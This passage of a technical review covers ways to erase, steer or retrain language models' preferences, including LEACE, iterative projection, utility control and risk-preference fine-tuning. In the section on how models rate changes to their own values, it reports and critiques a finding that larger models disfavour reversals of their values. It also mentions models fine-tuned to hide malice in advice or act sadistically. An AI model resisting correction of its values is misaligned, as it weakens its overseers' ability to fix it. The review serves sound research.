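h → h − 2(v·h)·v

With h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), subtracting twice h's projection onto v gives (−3, 4). This reverses the signal without erasing it, so a new probe could read it as well as before. The experiment also did not test choices, because it measured how closely the model's ratings matched human ratings.

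### Two coordinates with the same signal

A small example shows how a model can keep its preferences after losing a direction that predicts them well. Suppose a task's utility u is +1 if the model likes the task and −1 if it doesn't, and another feature e is +1 for a long request and −1 for a short one. All four combinations of u and e are equally common. Each activation has two coordinates, u and u + e.

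| Task | Activation | After deleting the first coordinate | After least-squares erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liked, long | (1, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 1) |
| Liked, short | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Disliked, long | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Disliked, short | (−1, −2) | (0, −2) | (0, −1) |

A least-squares probe puts all its weight on the first coordinate, which gives the utility exactly. Ablating the probe's direction sets that coordinate to zero, but the second coordinate still averages +1 for liked tasks and −1 for disliked ones. A new probe can use the second coordinate to predict utility with a correlation of 0.71.

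The example also shows that steering along a direction can control a model's choices even if the model barely depends on that direction. Suppose the model picks the task whose coordinates have the larger sum. The sum is 3 or 1 for liked tasks and −1 or −3 for disliked ones, so the model always picks a liked task over a disliked one. If the first coordinate is deleted, the liked task still wins in three of the four possible pairings and ties in the other. But adding 7 to the first coordinate of a disliked task makes the model pick it every time.

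### Repeating the projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, dealt with leftover signal by repeating the deletion. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), has three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the activations.
2. Project the activations onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors for which its weights give zero.
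3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations and repeat, until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common class.

Each classifier's weights are orthogonal to those of all the earlier ones, so a single projection matrix P can remove all their directions at once. The method also works for a regression probe, such as one that predicts utilities.

Ravfogel and colleagues used it to remove gender from word embeddings, which are vectors that stand for single words. A linear classifier could initially tell male-biased words from female-biased ones with 100% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 54.4% after ten rounds and 49.3% after 35. Deleting ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between "he" and "she", only lowered it to 80.7%, because much of the signal lay in other directions.

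Gilg and colleagues applied the same procedure to Gemma's preferences, using activations at the end-of-turn token in layer 32. They trained a probe, deleted its direction, trained another on what remained, and so on. After each deletion they measured how well the new probe predicted utilities for test tasks like those in training and for topics left out of training. Accuracy barely fell on the familiar kinds of task, but on left-out topics it collapsed after the first deletion. They conclude that the original preference vector carries the signal that generalises across topics, while later probes rely on features that correlate with utility only within particular topics.

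The later directions still carry information about personas. Across 20 persona prompts, the second direction tracked each persona's utilities almost as well as the original, with a median correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.58. The third had a mean correlation of about 0.50 for personas with positive or intrinsic values, but only 0.16 for prompts that inverted the model's usual preferences. The shifts that personas cause therefore occupy at least two dimensions.

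The vector also depends on the tasks used to fit it. When Gilg and colleagues refitted the utilities and the probe without Alpaca, their collection of everyday instructions, the new direction had a cosine of 0.705 with the original. Removing the original direction would therefore leave about 71% of the new vector's length. Probes trained on seven different personas were closer to orthogonal, with an average cosine of 0.09, but each still predicted the other personas' utilities to some extent. The two probes in the two-coordinate example are also orthogonal but read the same signal. Gilg and colleagues therefore claim only that a preference direction exists, not that it is unique.

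Repeated projection also removes information unrelated to the attribute. In the example, another round would delete the second coordinate, which holds the length of the request. *Shielded Representations* (2023) points out that every projection shortens the activations, which eventually reach zero. A single well-chosen projection can do less damage. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) deleted only the difference between the two groups' average vectors. This hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours.

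### Least-squares concept erasure

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out exactly when erasure is complete for linear readers. No linear predictor can beat a constant guess if, and only if, every coordinate of the activation has zero covariance with the attribute. For an attribute made of categories, this is the same as every category having the same average activation. Many affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) meet this condition, and least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE, is the one that changes the activations least:

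r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − m)

Here m is the average activation. W is the whitening matrix, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. P keeps only the part of the whitened activation that covaries with the attribute, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. Subtracting the result from x removes the attribute's signal.

For a single number such as a fitted utility, the formula simplifies to

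r(x) = x − c · [β·(x − m)] / (β·c)

where β is the weight vector of an ordinary least-squares probe and c lists the covariance of each coordinate with utility. The probe measures how much of the signal an activation contains, and the map subtracts that amount along c. Ablating the probe uses β for both jobs, so it leaves some signal behind unless β and c point the same way. In the two-coordinate example, β = (1, 0) and c = (1, 1), so LEACE subtracts the first coordinate from both and gives (0, e). The preference signal is gone and the length of the request is intact.

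LEACE minimises the average squared distance between the original activation x and the edited activation r(x) among all affine maps that remove the covariance. This average is 2 in the example, compared with 2.5 for deleting the difference between the group averages and 3 for two rounds of INLP. LEACE also minimises the average squared distance under any other inner product, such as one that weights some directions more than others. When the attribute is a continuous quantity like utility, the guarantee covers only predictors judged by squared error.

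Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on a classifier that predicted people's professions from their biographies, using activations from BERT, an early transformer. They measured gender bias as the difference between men and women in how often the classifier recognised members of a profession, combined over all professions. Erasing gender from the activations reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they retrained the classifier on the erased activations, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158, even though no linear predictor could recover gender from the activations overall.

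According to *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026), a successor called SPLINCE removes the activations' covariance with the unwanted concept and also preserves their covariance with a task the developer wants to protect. It can't do both if the concept and the task covary with the activations along the same direction, so it can't protect a capability that the activations encode in exactly the same way as preference.

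### Matching another group

Erasure prevents a linear classifier from telling two groups of activations apart, but it doesn't determine how the model will then behave. In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) point out that a model that can no longer distinguish toxic text from harmless text may even write more toxic text. They derived maps that change only one group, the source, so that it resembles a target group.

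If only the averages have to match, the smallest change is to add the difference between them:

h → h + μ_target − μ_source

This gives a formal justification for steering with a difference of means. It leaves the spread of the source group unchanged, so a second map also matches the covariance:

h → A(h − μ_source) + μ_target

A = Σs^(−1/2) (Σs^(1/2) Σt Σs^(1/2))^(1/2) Σs^(−1/2)

Σs and Σt are the covariance matrices of the source and the target. In one dimension, A is the target's standard deviation divided by the source's. If activations for disliked tasks have a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 2, and activations for liked tasks have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, an activation of −3 moves from one standard deviation below the disliked mean to one standard deviation below the liked mean, which is 0.

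Singh and colleagues also used the biographies, encoded by Llama2-7b, and mapped the activations for men onto those for women before training a profession classifier. Matching both mean and covariance reduced the gap from 0.143 to 0.085, while accuracy fell only from 78.6% to 78.3%. Matching the mean alone reduced the gap only to 0.139, and LEACE reduced it only to 0.133. In this model, at least, most of the usable information about gender was in the spread of the activations.

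They also mapped toxic activations onto non-toxic ones while GPT-2 (large) generated text. For each prompt, they sampled 25 continuations and recorded the toxicity score of the most toxic one. The average of these scores fell from 0.39 to 0.29. The text's perplexity, measured with a larger model, rose from 24.7 to 30.7, which usually means the text was less fluent. Some other methods lowered the toxicity score further, to about 0.21 to 0.24, but they required extra training or gradient calculations during generation.

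A map from disliked to liked tasks would be the equivalent for preferences, and it could weaken refusal for the same reason as positive steering.

### Folding an edit into the weights

An activation edit has to run again on every input, whereas a developer needs to change the weights only once, as *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) notes. Converting one into the other is exact when a linear layer reads the edited activation. If the edit is h → Ah + b and the layer then multiplies by M and adds d,

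M(Ah + b) + d = (MA)h + (Mb + d)

After the developer replaces M with MA and d with Mb + d, the model gives the same output as it would with a separate editing step. Ravfogel and colleagues used the simplest case, W(Px) = (WP)x, to see which words' weights their projection had changed most.

This is harder in a transformer because many matrices read the residual stream. Changing those in one layer hides the signal from that layer, but the original vector still passes to the next. Keeping the signal hidden requires changing every later matrix that reads the stream, or else every matrix that writes to it. Transformers also rescale the vector before each layer reads it, by an amount that depends on the vector's length, so an edit made before the rescaling doesn't fold exactly into the matrix that reads the result. Belrose and colleagues avoided this problem by editing immediately after the rescaling.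 The maps in *Representation Surgery* don't fold into a single matrix because they apply only to activations that some test assigns to the source group.

Folding makes an edit harder to undo. A developer who added a steering vector to a constant term can subtract it again, but a projection discards information that can't be recovered from v alone. When the edit projects out v, a matrix M that reads from the stream loses the part (Mv)vᵀ, which the developer can restore if they saved Mv before the edit. For a matrix that writes to the stream, they would need to save vᵀM instead. Without these saved values or the original weights, they can reverse the edit only by training the model further. The edited model also applies the change to every response, so comparing its behaviour with and without the edit requires a second copy of the model.

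### What a linear guarantee leaves open

LEACE's guarantee applies only to linear predictors that take the edited layer as input, on data like that used to fit the map. Transformer layers are nonlinear, so the guarantee does not cover them. After 35 rounds of INLP had reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on gender to chance, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy, though a different nonlinear classifier did no better than chance. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that, without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, it is intractable to prevent every nonlinear predictor from recovering the targeted information while preserving all other information.

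Even a linear reader can sometimes recover erased information within a subset of the data. Ravfogel and colleagues warned that gender might be unreadable across all biographies but readable among nurses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore distinguishes erasure over a whole dataset from erasure within each category of the task. Gender information left within professions may partly explain why the profession classifier regained much of its bias when Belrose and colleagues retrained it, since they measured bias by comparing men and women in the same profession. Similarly, utility could be unreadable across all tasks but readable among coding tasks, which would matter because a user's real alternatives are often similar tasks.

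*Erasing the Wrong Thing* also shows that a linear score can still be useful for ranking when the group averages are equal. Suppose every disliked task scores 0, while liked tasks score 1 four times out of five and −4 otherwise. Both groups average 0, yet a liked task scores higher than a disliked one 80% of the time. This matters especially for preferences, because choosing between two tasks means ranking them.

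Later layers can also recompute what an edit removed. Belrose and colleagues therefore developed concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer. They fit the maps in order from the first layer to the last, since each edit changes the activations that reach the next layer. Removing part-of-speech information this way raised the prediction loss of LLaMA 7B from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing random subspaces of the same size left the loss at 0.69, but an older, less precise erasure method raised it to 3.24. They note that using only the older method would have led them to overestimate how much the model depends on parts of speech. Erasing a preference with similarly low precision could change a model's choices mainly by damaging other features.

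An edit can also affect tokens that come after it stops. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) studies this with prompts that ask a model for any number in a range, so every answer is equally valid. The edit ends before the model processes a digit that the compared runs share. Because the visible text is then the same, any later difference must come from the internal state the edit left behind.

Experiments are therefore needed to show whether erasing preference information changes a model's choices, and few address this. The ablation experiment in Gemma measured choices but deleted only one direction. The repeated projection removed several directions from recorded activations, without running the model on the edited activations.

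*Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (Bianco and Shiller, 2026) reports a related test on Gemma-2-9B-it. The model had to pick 1, 2 or 3 to maximise its points, with a description of pain attached to 3 or of pleasure attached to 2. Bianco and Shiller steered and ablated the direction separating pain from pleasure in the first 16 of the model's 42 layers, and measured how strongly the model favoured 2 over 3. Steering shifted this margin. Interventions on individual attention heads, the parallel units through which a layer draws on earlier tokens, suggested that the effect is spread across several heads. This is consistent with redundancy, although the direction represents described pain and pleasure and was not fitted to the model's own choices.

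No study appears to have fitted a multi-direction projection, a covariance-matching map or LEACE to a model's utilities and then measured the model's choices again. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that deleting one direction may have been too small a change, and that they would need to ablate a larger subspace to rule this out.

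## Rewriting a model's utilities by fine-tuning on choices

Fine-tuning on choices trains a model to give particular answers without specifying what changes inside it, whereas an edit to activations changes the representation directly and leaves the resulting choices open. Mazeika and colleagues call their version utility control, and used it to try to replace the preferences of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, with those of a simulated citizens' assembly. Unlike training that only adjusts surface behaviour, utility control is meant to reshape the model's underlying preferences. Their results show fairly clearly that the model's answers changed, but much less clearly that its underlying preferences did.

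### The assembly

A citizens' assembly is a randomly selected group of people who deliberate on a contested question. Mazeika and colleagues simulated one by using Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a larger model from the same family, to play every member. Each member had a profile drawn from 2023 US census data, with an age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, household income, marital status and home state. The researchers added a party affiliation to each profile.

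The paper's two versions, both from February 2025, use different assemblies. In the original, ten citizens considered each question. On each of two turns, a randomly chosen citizen gave an opinion of one to three sentences, which all ten saw. Each citizen then reasoned briefly and voted. In the revision by Mazeika and colleagues, six citizens voted without discussion.

The revision also made each citizen a Democrat or a Republican with equal probability, whereas the original matched party affiliations to each state's actual party split. The revision's prompt told Democrats not to take far-left positions and Republicans not to take moderate ones. These instructions push the simulated electorate to the right, presumably to offset the larger model's own leanings, so the researchers partly decided where the assembly's political centre would lie.

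The target is therefore a language model's estimate of how Americans would vote. That is enough to test whether the training method works, and Mazeika and colleagues present it as a proof of concept.

### Training on the share of votes

If 7 of 10 citizens choose option A, the target probability p for A is 0.7. The loss for that question is

−p · log P(A) − (1 − p) · log P(B)

where P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities the model gives to the two answer letters. With p = 0.7, the loss is lowest when the model also gives A a probability of 0.7, where it equals 0.61. A model that answered A with 99% confidence would have a loss of 1.39, even though it agreed with the majority. The training therefore teaches the model how divided the assembly was as well as which side won, and it pushes the model towards indifference wherever the citizens split evenly.

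Each target is based on very few votes. If 70% of the relevant population would choose A, the share in a sample of ten independent voters has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, and in a sample of six about 19. Much of this noise should cancel out, because the questions compare only 373 outcomes, and each outcome appears in about 68 training questions in the original and 55 in the revision.

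The second part of the training objective penalizes changes to the model's activations on general text. The original version combined this penalty with an ordinary next-token loss on the same text. The revision dropped that loss and froze the output head, the final matrix that turns activations into token probabilities. Mazeika and colleagues say the penalty preserved the model's performance in this set-up, but they give no figures.

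### What the model learned

They measured agreement as the share of test questions on which the model preferred the option that won the assembly's vote.

| | Original | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens per question | 10 | 6 |
| Discussion | Two turns | None |
| Training questions | 12,745 | 10,196 |
| Test questions | 3,187 | 2,550 |
| Passes through the training data | 1 | 2 |
| Agreement before training | 41.7% | 73.2% |
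| Agreement after training | 79.6% | 90.6% |

Training removed about 65% of the disagreements in both versions, although the gain was 38 points in the original and 17 in the other. The gains differ mostly because the same untrained model agreed with the simulated assembly 41.7% of the time in the original and 73.2% in the other version, so the figure before training depends heavily on how the researchers set up and scored the vote. The lower figure is odd because answering at random should give about 50%. Tied votes could lower it if the scoring counted them as disagreements, but ties are possible with either six or ten voters, and neither version explains the change.

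The test questions were new pairs, but most of the outcomes in them had appeared in training. A model that had learned a single number for each of the 373 outcomes could answer nearly all of the questions. A utility is such a number, so the result fits the claim that training rewrote the model's utilities. It doesn't show how the model would treat an outcome that never appeared in training.

The evidence on that point comes from political preferences. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to 150 US policy proposals, such as abolishing the federal death penalty, for several models and for more than 30 simulated politicians and party averages. They then plotted the models, politicians and party averages on the two directions along which these utilities varied most. The first direction accounted for 72.7% of the variation and separated left from right. Most models clustered on the left. After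 training, Llama-3.1-8B had moved on the plot, and Mazeika and colleagues describe its political bias as visibly reduced, though they give no number for the change.

Mazeika and colleagues take this as evidence of significant generalisation, and they repeat in their NeurIPS 2025 abstract that the method carries over to new scenarios. The plot does suggest that training affected more than the questions in the training set, but politics may not have been new to the model, because their general list of outcomes already includes some policies, such as a national carbon tax. Llama-3.3-70B also simulated both the assembly and the politicians on the plot, so the plot is not independent of the training target. Finally, a model near the middle may hold a mix of left-wing and right-wing positions, or may have become nearly indifferent between policies, as training on evenly split votes would encourage.

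Their motivating examples also include models that value lives in different countries unequally. Their diagram of the method shows a model trading those lives one for one after training, but they report no exchange rates for the trained model.

### Side effects and the missing look inside

The original version reports no side effects. The revision adds one measure from the open-ended questions, the share of answers that name the model's highest-utility option, which fell from 36.6% to 30.0%. Mazeika and colleagues describe the share as mostly preserved and infer that the model still uses its utilities.

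This measure may be a weak test of whether training changed more than the model's answers to "A or B" questions. If training had only changed which letter the model gives, its open answers would still follow the old preferences and would match the new utilities less often. But the model already agreed with the revised assembly on 73.2% of questions before training, so many of its favourite options may have been the same before and after. In that case, open answers that still followed the old preferences would match the new utilities too. A better test would be how often the model named the assembly's favourite on questions where the old and new favourites differed, but the paper doesn't report this.

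They also report no MMLU or other capability score after training, no test of refusal, no measure of coherence and no choices with a neutral option. The penalty on activation changes gives some reason to expect limited damage on general text, but it is a training target and doesn't show how much damage occurred.

The researchers also don't report checking the fine-tuned model's activations for a changed preference, although they had a method for doing so. Elsewhere in the paper, they train linear probes to predict utilities from the activations of several models, including Llama-3.1-8B before fine-tuning. The probes were more accurate in larger models, which the researchers cite as evidence that the utilities exist inside the network.

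Because the output head was frozen, if the model's answers changed, the activations entering the head must have changed on those questions. But that change could be a late switch from "A" to "B" just as easily as a new evaluation of the two outcomes.

### How models rate a change to their own preferences

Part of the case for utility control comes from an experiment on how models view such changes. Mazeika and colleagues tested what they call corrigibility, the willingness to accept changes to one's values. They built their score in four steps:

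1. Take two outcomes from the main set, such as a kayak and a coffee mug, and note which one the model currently prefers.
2. Write a new outcome describing a future in which the model has the opposite preference.
3. Record the severity of this reversal, which is the gap between the two current utilities.
4. Fit utilities again with the reversals included, and correlate each reversal's severity with its utility.

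A negative score means that the model assigns lower utility to reversals of stronger preferences. Across the models tested, the score correlated at −64.0% with accuracy on MMLU, which the paper uses as a proxy for scale. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models are less inclined to accept substantial changes to their values. The revision kept this result but withdrew two weaker trends with scale, concerning non-coercive power and the spread of similar AIs (both correlations were near 32%).

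The score measures how a model's dislike of reversals varies with their severity, not how strong that dislike is overall. Suppose three reversals have severities of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. A model that gives them utilities of 0.2, −0.1 and −0.4 scores −1, the lowest possible. A model that gives them −2.0, −1.9 and −2.0 scores 0, even though it ranks all three low. The second model counts as more corrigible, but it is hardly more willing to accept change.

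Noise could also produce part of the trend. The smaller models in the paper make less consistent choices, which makes both their severities and their ratings of reversals noisier and pulls any correlation towards zero. As choices become more consistent, the score could become more negative even if the models' attitudes don't change. The models also come from a handful of families with shared training methods, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent models would.

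Mazeika and colleagues call the pattern concerning but say it does not indicate that present-day models actively resist changes to their values. The models compared written descriptions of possible futures, and none faced an actual change that it could have obstructed. Fine-tuning on fixed answers also gives a model little room to resist, because the training targets stay the same whatever the model writes.

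### Where the training could put the change

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, a and b, and before training the model picks the task with the higher a. A probe fitted at that point reads a. Fine-tuning then gives the model different preferences, which could happen in at least three ways:

- Training changes a itself, so that newly favoured tasks have higher values. The old probe predicts the new choices.
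- Training leaves a alone, and later layers now choose by b. The old probe still reports the old preferences, and only a new probe finds the new ones.
- Training leaves a alone, and later layers now pick the task with the lower value. The old probe predicts the new choices with the sign reversed.

All three could produce the same answers, so measuring agreement with an assembly can't distinguish them. Applying a probe trained before fine-tuning to the fine-tuned model can help. Gilg and colleagues did this in two settings and got very different results.

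In one test, Gilg and colleagues used character-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same model that Mazeika and colleagues had trained on the assembly's votes. Maiya and colleagues (2025) had released these versions, each with LoRA adapters that give it a trait such as humour, remorse, sarcasm or sycophancy. Gilg and colleagues fitted utilities to 1,000 tasks for the original model and for each character. They then trained a probe on the original model's activations and applied it to the characters' activations, with no persona prompt.

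As with the prompted personas, the baseline was the correlation between the original model's utilities and the persona's. The probe beat this baseline for all eleven personas. The largest gain came from a model trained to hide malice in apparently helpful advice. Its utilities had a correlation of −0.14 with the original model's, but 0.25 with the old probe's predictions. Gilg and colleagues chose the best of five layers separately for each persona, which favours the probe, but this is unlikely to explain a gain this large.

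Their other test used the sadistic model they had made by fine-tuning Qwen-3.5-122B for one pass on 1,485 examples, half of them sadistic responses and half harmful medical and financial advice. Only half of the sadistic examples included a persona prompt, so that the model would learn the character instead of depending on the prompt. After training, it refused only 4% of the time, and its MMLU and GSM8K scores had barely changed.

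The probe trained on the default assistant failed on the sadist's activations, predicting the sadist's utilities with a correlation of −0.10. A probe trained on the sadist predicted the default assistant's utilities with a correlation of only 0.05. Each probe did well on the model it was trained on, with correlations of 0.94 for the assistant and 0.71 for the sadist. The sadist's utilities were noisier, which limits how well any probe could predict them, but noise can't explain the near-zero result when the sadist's own probe reached 0.71. After training, a linear probe could still read the sadist's preferences, but along a different direction from the assistant's.

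### Why the two tests might disagree

The results may conflict partly because they were scored differently. For the Llama characters, a probe succeeded if it beat the correlation between the two models' utilities, and Gilg and colleagues don't report that correlation for the sadist. It is probably negative, because the sadist ranked harmful topics highest and mathematics lowest, roughly the reverse of the assistant. If it were below −0.10, the Qwen probe would have passed the Llama test. But scoring is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the old probe predicted even the malicious Llama's utilities with a correlation of 0.25, and transfer between prompted personas in Gemma was typically between 0.4 and 0.7.

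The training also differed. Traits such as humour may leave most preferences between tasks in place, whereas the sadist's training overturned them. A reversed ranking alone can't explain the failure, since the malicious Llama's utilities were also slightly negatively correlated with the original's. The Llama characters were trained with LoRA, which restricts training to low-rank changes in the weights, and this may matter more. Gilg and colleagues also recorded the sadist's activations with the sadist prompt present, so this test changed both the weights and the prompt, though in Gemma prompts alone had left much of the transfer intact.

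The model itself may also matter. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a smaller network may have to compress the preferences of different personas into a shared set of directions, while a larger one has room to keep them separate. Qwen's mixture-of-experts design could also help separate them. An earlier result fits this explanation, since the evil persona prompt alone reversed the probe's gap between harmful and harmless tasks in Gemma but not in Qwen.

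The existing results can't separate these explanations, because Qwen differed from Llama in size, design and training. Testing transfer between prompted personas in Qwen would show whether the model is responsible, and training a sadistic persona into Llama or Gemma with the same data would show whether the training is responsible.

Gilg and colleagues compared the old probe's readings on the sadist with the sadist's utilities. Correlating those same readings with the assistant's utilities would show, without any new training, whether the old evaluation is still there. A high correlation would mean that Qwen still computes what the assistant would have liked but now chooses on some other basis. A low one would mean that the old signal is gone or has moved to where the old probe can't detect it.

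Their results on prompted personas give some reason to expect traces of the old preferences to remain. When they trained a probe on one persona in Gemma and applied it to another, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.43 with the second persona's preferences and 0.67 with the first's. A probe used outside the setting where it was trained can therefore give predictions closer to the old preferences than to the current ones.

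### A small change in direction can hide a large change in features

A developer who skips these questions and only checks how far the activations moved during training can be misled, as *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) shows. The usual measure of this movement is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Chopra fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B, each on a different task, and compared their activations on held-out examples before and after training.

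He also compared them through a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation as a combination of a few active features. The autoencoder came from the model before fine-tuning and stayed fixed throughout. These are the similarities at layer 22 of 26, using a dictionary of about 262,000 features:

| Fine-tuning task | Raw activations | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.960 | 0.557 |
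| School mathematics | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Raw similarity stayed at or above 0.960 at every layer he tested, while feature similarity fell much further, especially in the later layers. The paper's introduction gives the lowest feature similarity as 0.509, but its detailed results give 0.557. Training also changed features with no apparent connection to the task.

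Some of the divergence may come from the autoencoder. A feature switches on only when its reading passes a threshold, so a small change in the activation can turn it on or off. Chopra argues that any difference must come from the model because the autoencoder never changed. Using a fixed autoencoder does rule out changes in the measurement tool, but one trained on the original model may fit the new activations poorly. He cites earlier work in which such autoencoders reconstructed fine-tuned activations less well. The size of the drop in feature similarity is therefore hard to interpret. The study also covers only one small model and didn't test preferences.

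Geometry alone gives a reason not to rely on raw similarity, even without the autoencoder. Steering reversed Gemma-3-27B's choices by adding a vector 6% as long as the average activation. Adding a vector of that size to an activation of average length can't reduce the cosine similarity below about 0.998. A similarity of 0.960 corresponds to an angle of 16 degrees, which allows a component perpendicular to the original activation and 28% of the activation's length. A model could therefore reverse its preferences while its activations looked almost unchanged by this measure.

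Fine-tuning changes an old probe's reading by w·δ, where w is the probe's weight vector and δ is the change in the activation. If δ is the same for every task, all the readings shift equally and their ranking stays the same. If δ varies between tasks but is orthogonal to w, the readings don't change, even if the model now chooses using the part of the activation that changed. Chopra's measurements suggest that training changes different activations in different ways. After he subtracted the average change, a single direction still accounted for between 68% and 89% of the remaining variation at layer 7, depending on the task. At layer 22, the largest share for one direction was between 17% and 33%, so the changes there were spread over many more directions.

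A probe trained before fine-tuning may no longer measure the preference afterwards. Its output may stay the same because the model now represents the preference along another direction, or it may change even though the model no longer uses the probe's direction to choose. It is safer to collect new choices from the fine-tuned model, fit new utilities to them and train a new probe, keeping the old one for comparison.

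Fitting the original probe on several personas might keep it accurate for longer. Gilg and colleagues found that a probe's average correlation on an unseen persona rose from 0.49 with one training persona to 0.71 with four, with the total number of training tasks held at 2,000. Those personas were created by prompting, and Gilg and colleagues didn't test a probe trained on several personas on the sadist.

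## Training in one specified preference

Utility control was an attempt to replace all of a model's preferences. A developer may instead want to change a single preference, such as how much risk a model accepts when it picks an investment. Success is then easier to define, because the developer can write down in advance what the model should choose, but training should also leave far more of the model's behaviour unchanged.

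### Setting the gap between two answers

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to have a chosen attitude to financial risk. Each question describes two portfolios, A and B, by their expected return μ and standard deviation σ (both in per cent), and the model answers with one letter. The utility it should apply is

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

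The term in brackets is the average squared return, which rises with risk, and β sets its weight. At β = 0 only the expected return matters, and a positive β means risk aversion. The researchers trained one copy of the model towards β = 0.0001, which is close to indifference about risk, and another towards β = 0.0045. Suppose A has an expected return of 6% with a standard deviation of 10%, and B has an expected return of 10% with a standard deviation of 40%. At β = 0.0001 the utilities of A and B are 5.99 and 9.83, so the model should pick B. At β = 0.0045 they are 5.39 and 2.35, so it should pick A.

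Before producing a token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. A token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit, so the gap between the logits of "A" and "B" fixes the odds between them. The training loss, which Buchanan and Foster call structural, sets a target for that gap:

target gap = κ · (V_A − V_B)

loss = average of (actual gap − target gap)²

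The number κ converts units of utility into logits. With κ = 2 and a utility difference of 0.5, the target gap is 1.0. The odds are then e¹, or about 2.7 to 1, which gives A a 73% chance if the model answers with one of the two letters. A model with a gap of 3 would pick A 95% of the time and incur a loss of 4, even though it favours the right portfolio. (The full version of the loss grows more slowly for large errors.)

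This is almost the Thurstonian model, but with a different bell-shaped distribution for the noise. The formula also gives an exact target for any pair of portfolios, whereas utility control estimated its targets from six or ten simulated votes.

Buchanan and Foster describe the logits as a utility index that they can observe directly. That is true in a limited sense. The gap between the two answers' logits equals the log odds of one answer over the other, so anyone could estimate it by asking the same question enough times. Reading the logits makes this repeated sampling unnecessary, but it still measures only the network's output.

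The loss therefore acts on outputs and doesn't specify how the model should represent risk or value in its activations. Buchanan and Foster didn't compare activations before and after training, so any change in the internal representation of the preference has to be inferred from the model's answers, as with utility control.

### Blocking the shortcuts

A model could get the relation between utility and logits roughly right and still choose badly. Buchanan and Foster also added "invariance terms" to block particular shortcuts.

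One shortcut is for the model to favour the first label whatever it describes. Across the seven untrained open-weight models in the study, position decided none of the choices when one portfolio was better on both return and risk, 14% when the model had to trade one against the other, and 42% when the two had equal utility. To discourage this shortcut, one invariance term presents the same portfolio under both labels and penalises any gap between the first label's logit and the second's. Another presents each pair in both orders and penalises the sum of the two gaps. If a model prefers a portfolio by 1.0 logits and leans towards "A" by 0.5, its gap is 1.5 when that portfolio comes first and −0.5 when it comes second. The sum is 1.0, twice the lean. The preference cancels out, so the term doesn't penalise it.

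The gap also doesn't measure the total probability of the two letters, so a model could have exactly the right gap and still nearly always answer with some other word. The term −log(P(A) + P(B)) prevents this, and is 0 when the letters have all the probability and 0.69 when they have half of it.

The third shortcut appears when the question includes a dominated option, a portfolio C with a lower return and a higher risk than both A and B. Adding C shouldn't change the odds between A and B. The training presents the three portfolios in all six orders and pulls the average A–B gap towards both the target and the model's own gap on the two-option question. It treats the two-option gap as fixed in this comparison, so that the model can't reduce the difference by changing its two-option answer. Errors in different orders could still cancel out in the average, so the training also penalizes the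 spread between orders.

The remaining terms concern the shape of the preference. One checks that the gap changes at the right rate when a portfolio's return or risk changes slightly, which discourages a model from fitting the training questions while behaving erratically between them. Another discourages cyclic preferences by requiring the A–B and B–C gaps to add up to the A–C gap. The last takes a path of portfolios running from worse than a reference portfolio to better than it, and requires the model to pass smoothly through indifference.

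### How close the trained models came

Buchanan and Foster tested the models on new pairs of portfolios. They regressed the logit gap on the differences in μ and in μ² + σ², and calculated β from the ratio of the two slopes, in which κ cancels out.

| | Untrained | Target β = 0.0001 | Target β = 0.0045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered β | 0.0091 | 0.000087 | 0.00456 |
| Recovered κ | 0.039 | 1.001 | 0.719 |
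| Share of variance explained | 0.886 | 0.999 | 0.994 |
| Probability on valid letters | 90.2% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Even treatment of identical portfolios (1 is best) | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.987 |
| Stability when C appears (1 is best) | 0.920 | 0.948 | 0.800 |
| Triples without a cycle | 99.4% | 100% | 95.8% |

The recovered values miss their targets by 13% and 1.3%. Buchanan and Foster say that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but their printed standard errors (0.000003 and 0.000017) place both well outside them. The misses hardly matter for choosing portfolios. In the example pair above, they change utility differences of more than 3 by 0.02 and 0.09.

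Relative to how strongly each model responds to the portfolios, the β = 0.0045 model is much steadier than the untrained model when C is added, although its stability score is lower (0.800, compared with 0.920). The lower score is mostly an effect of how the index works. If adding C changes the A–B gap by D logits, the index is 2/(1 + e^|D|), so the scores correspond to changes of about 0.41 logits in the trained model and 0.16 in the untrained one. The untrained model's κ is so small that 0.16 logits corresponds to about 4 units of utility, whereas 0.41 logits in the trained model corresponds to about 0.6. These conversions are rough because the scores are averages.

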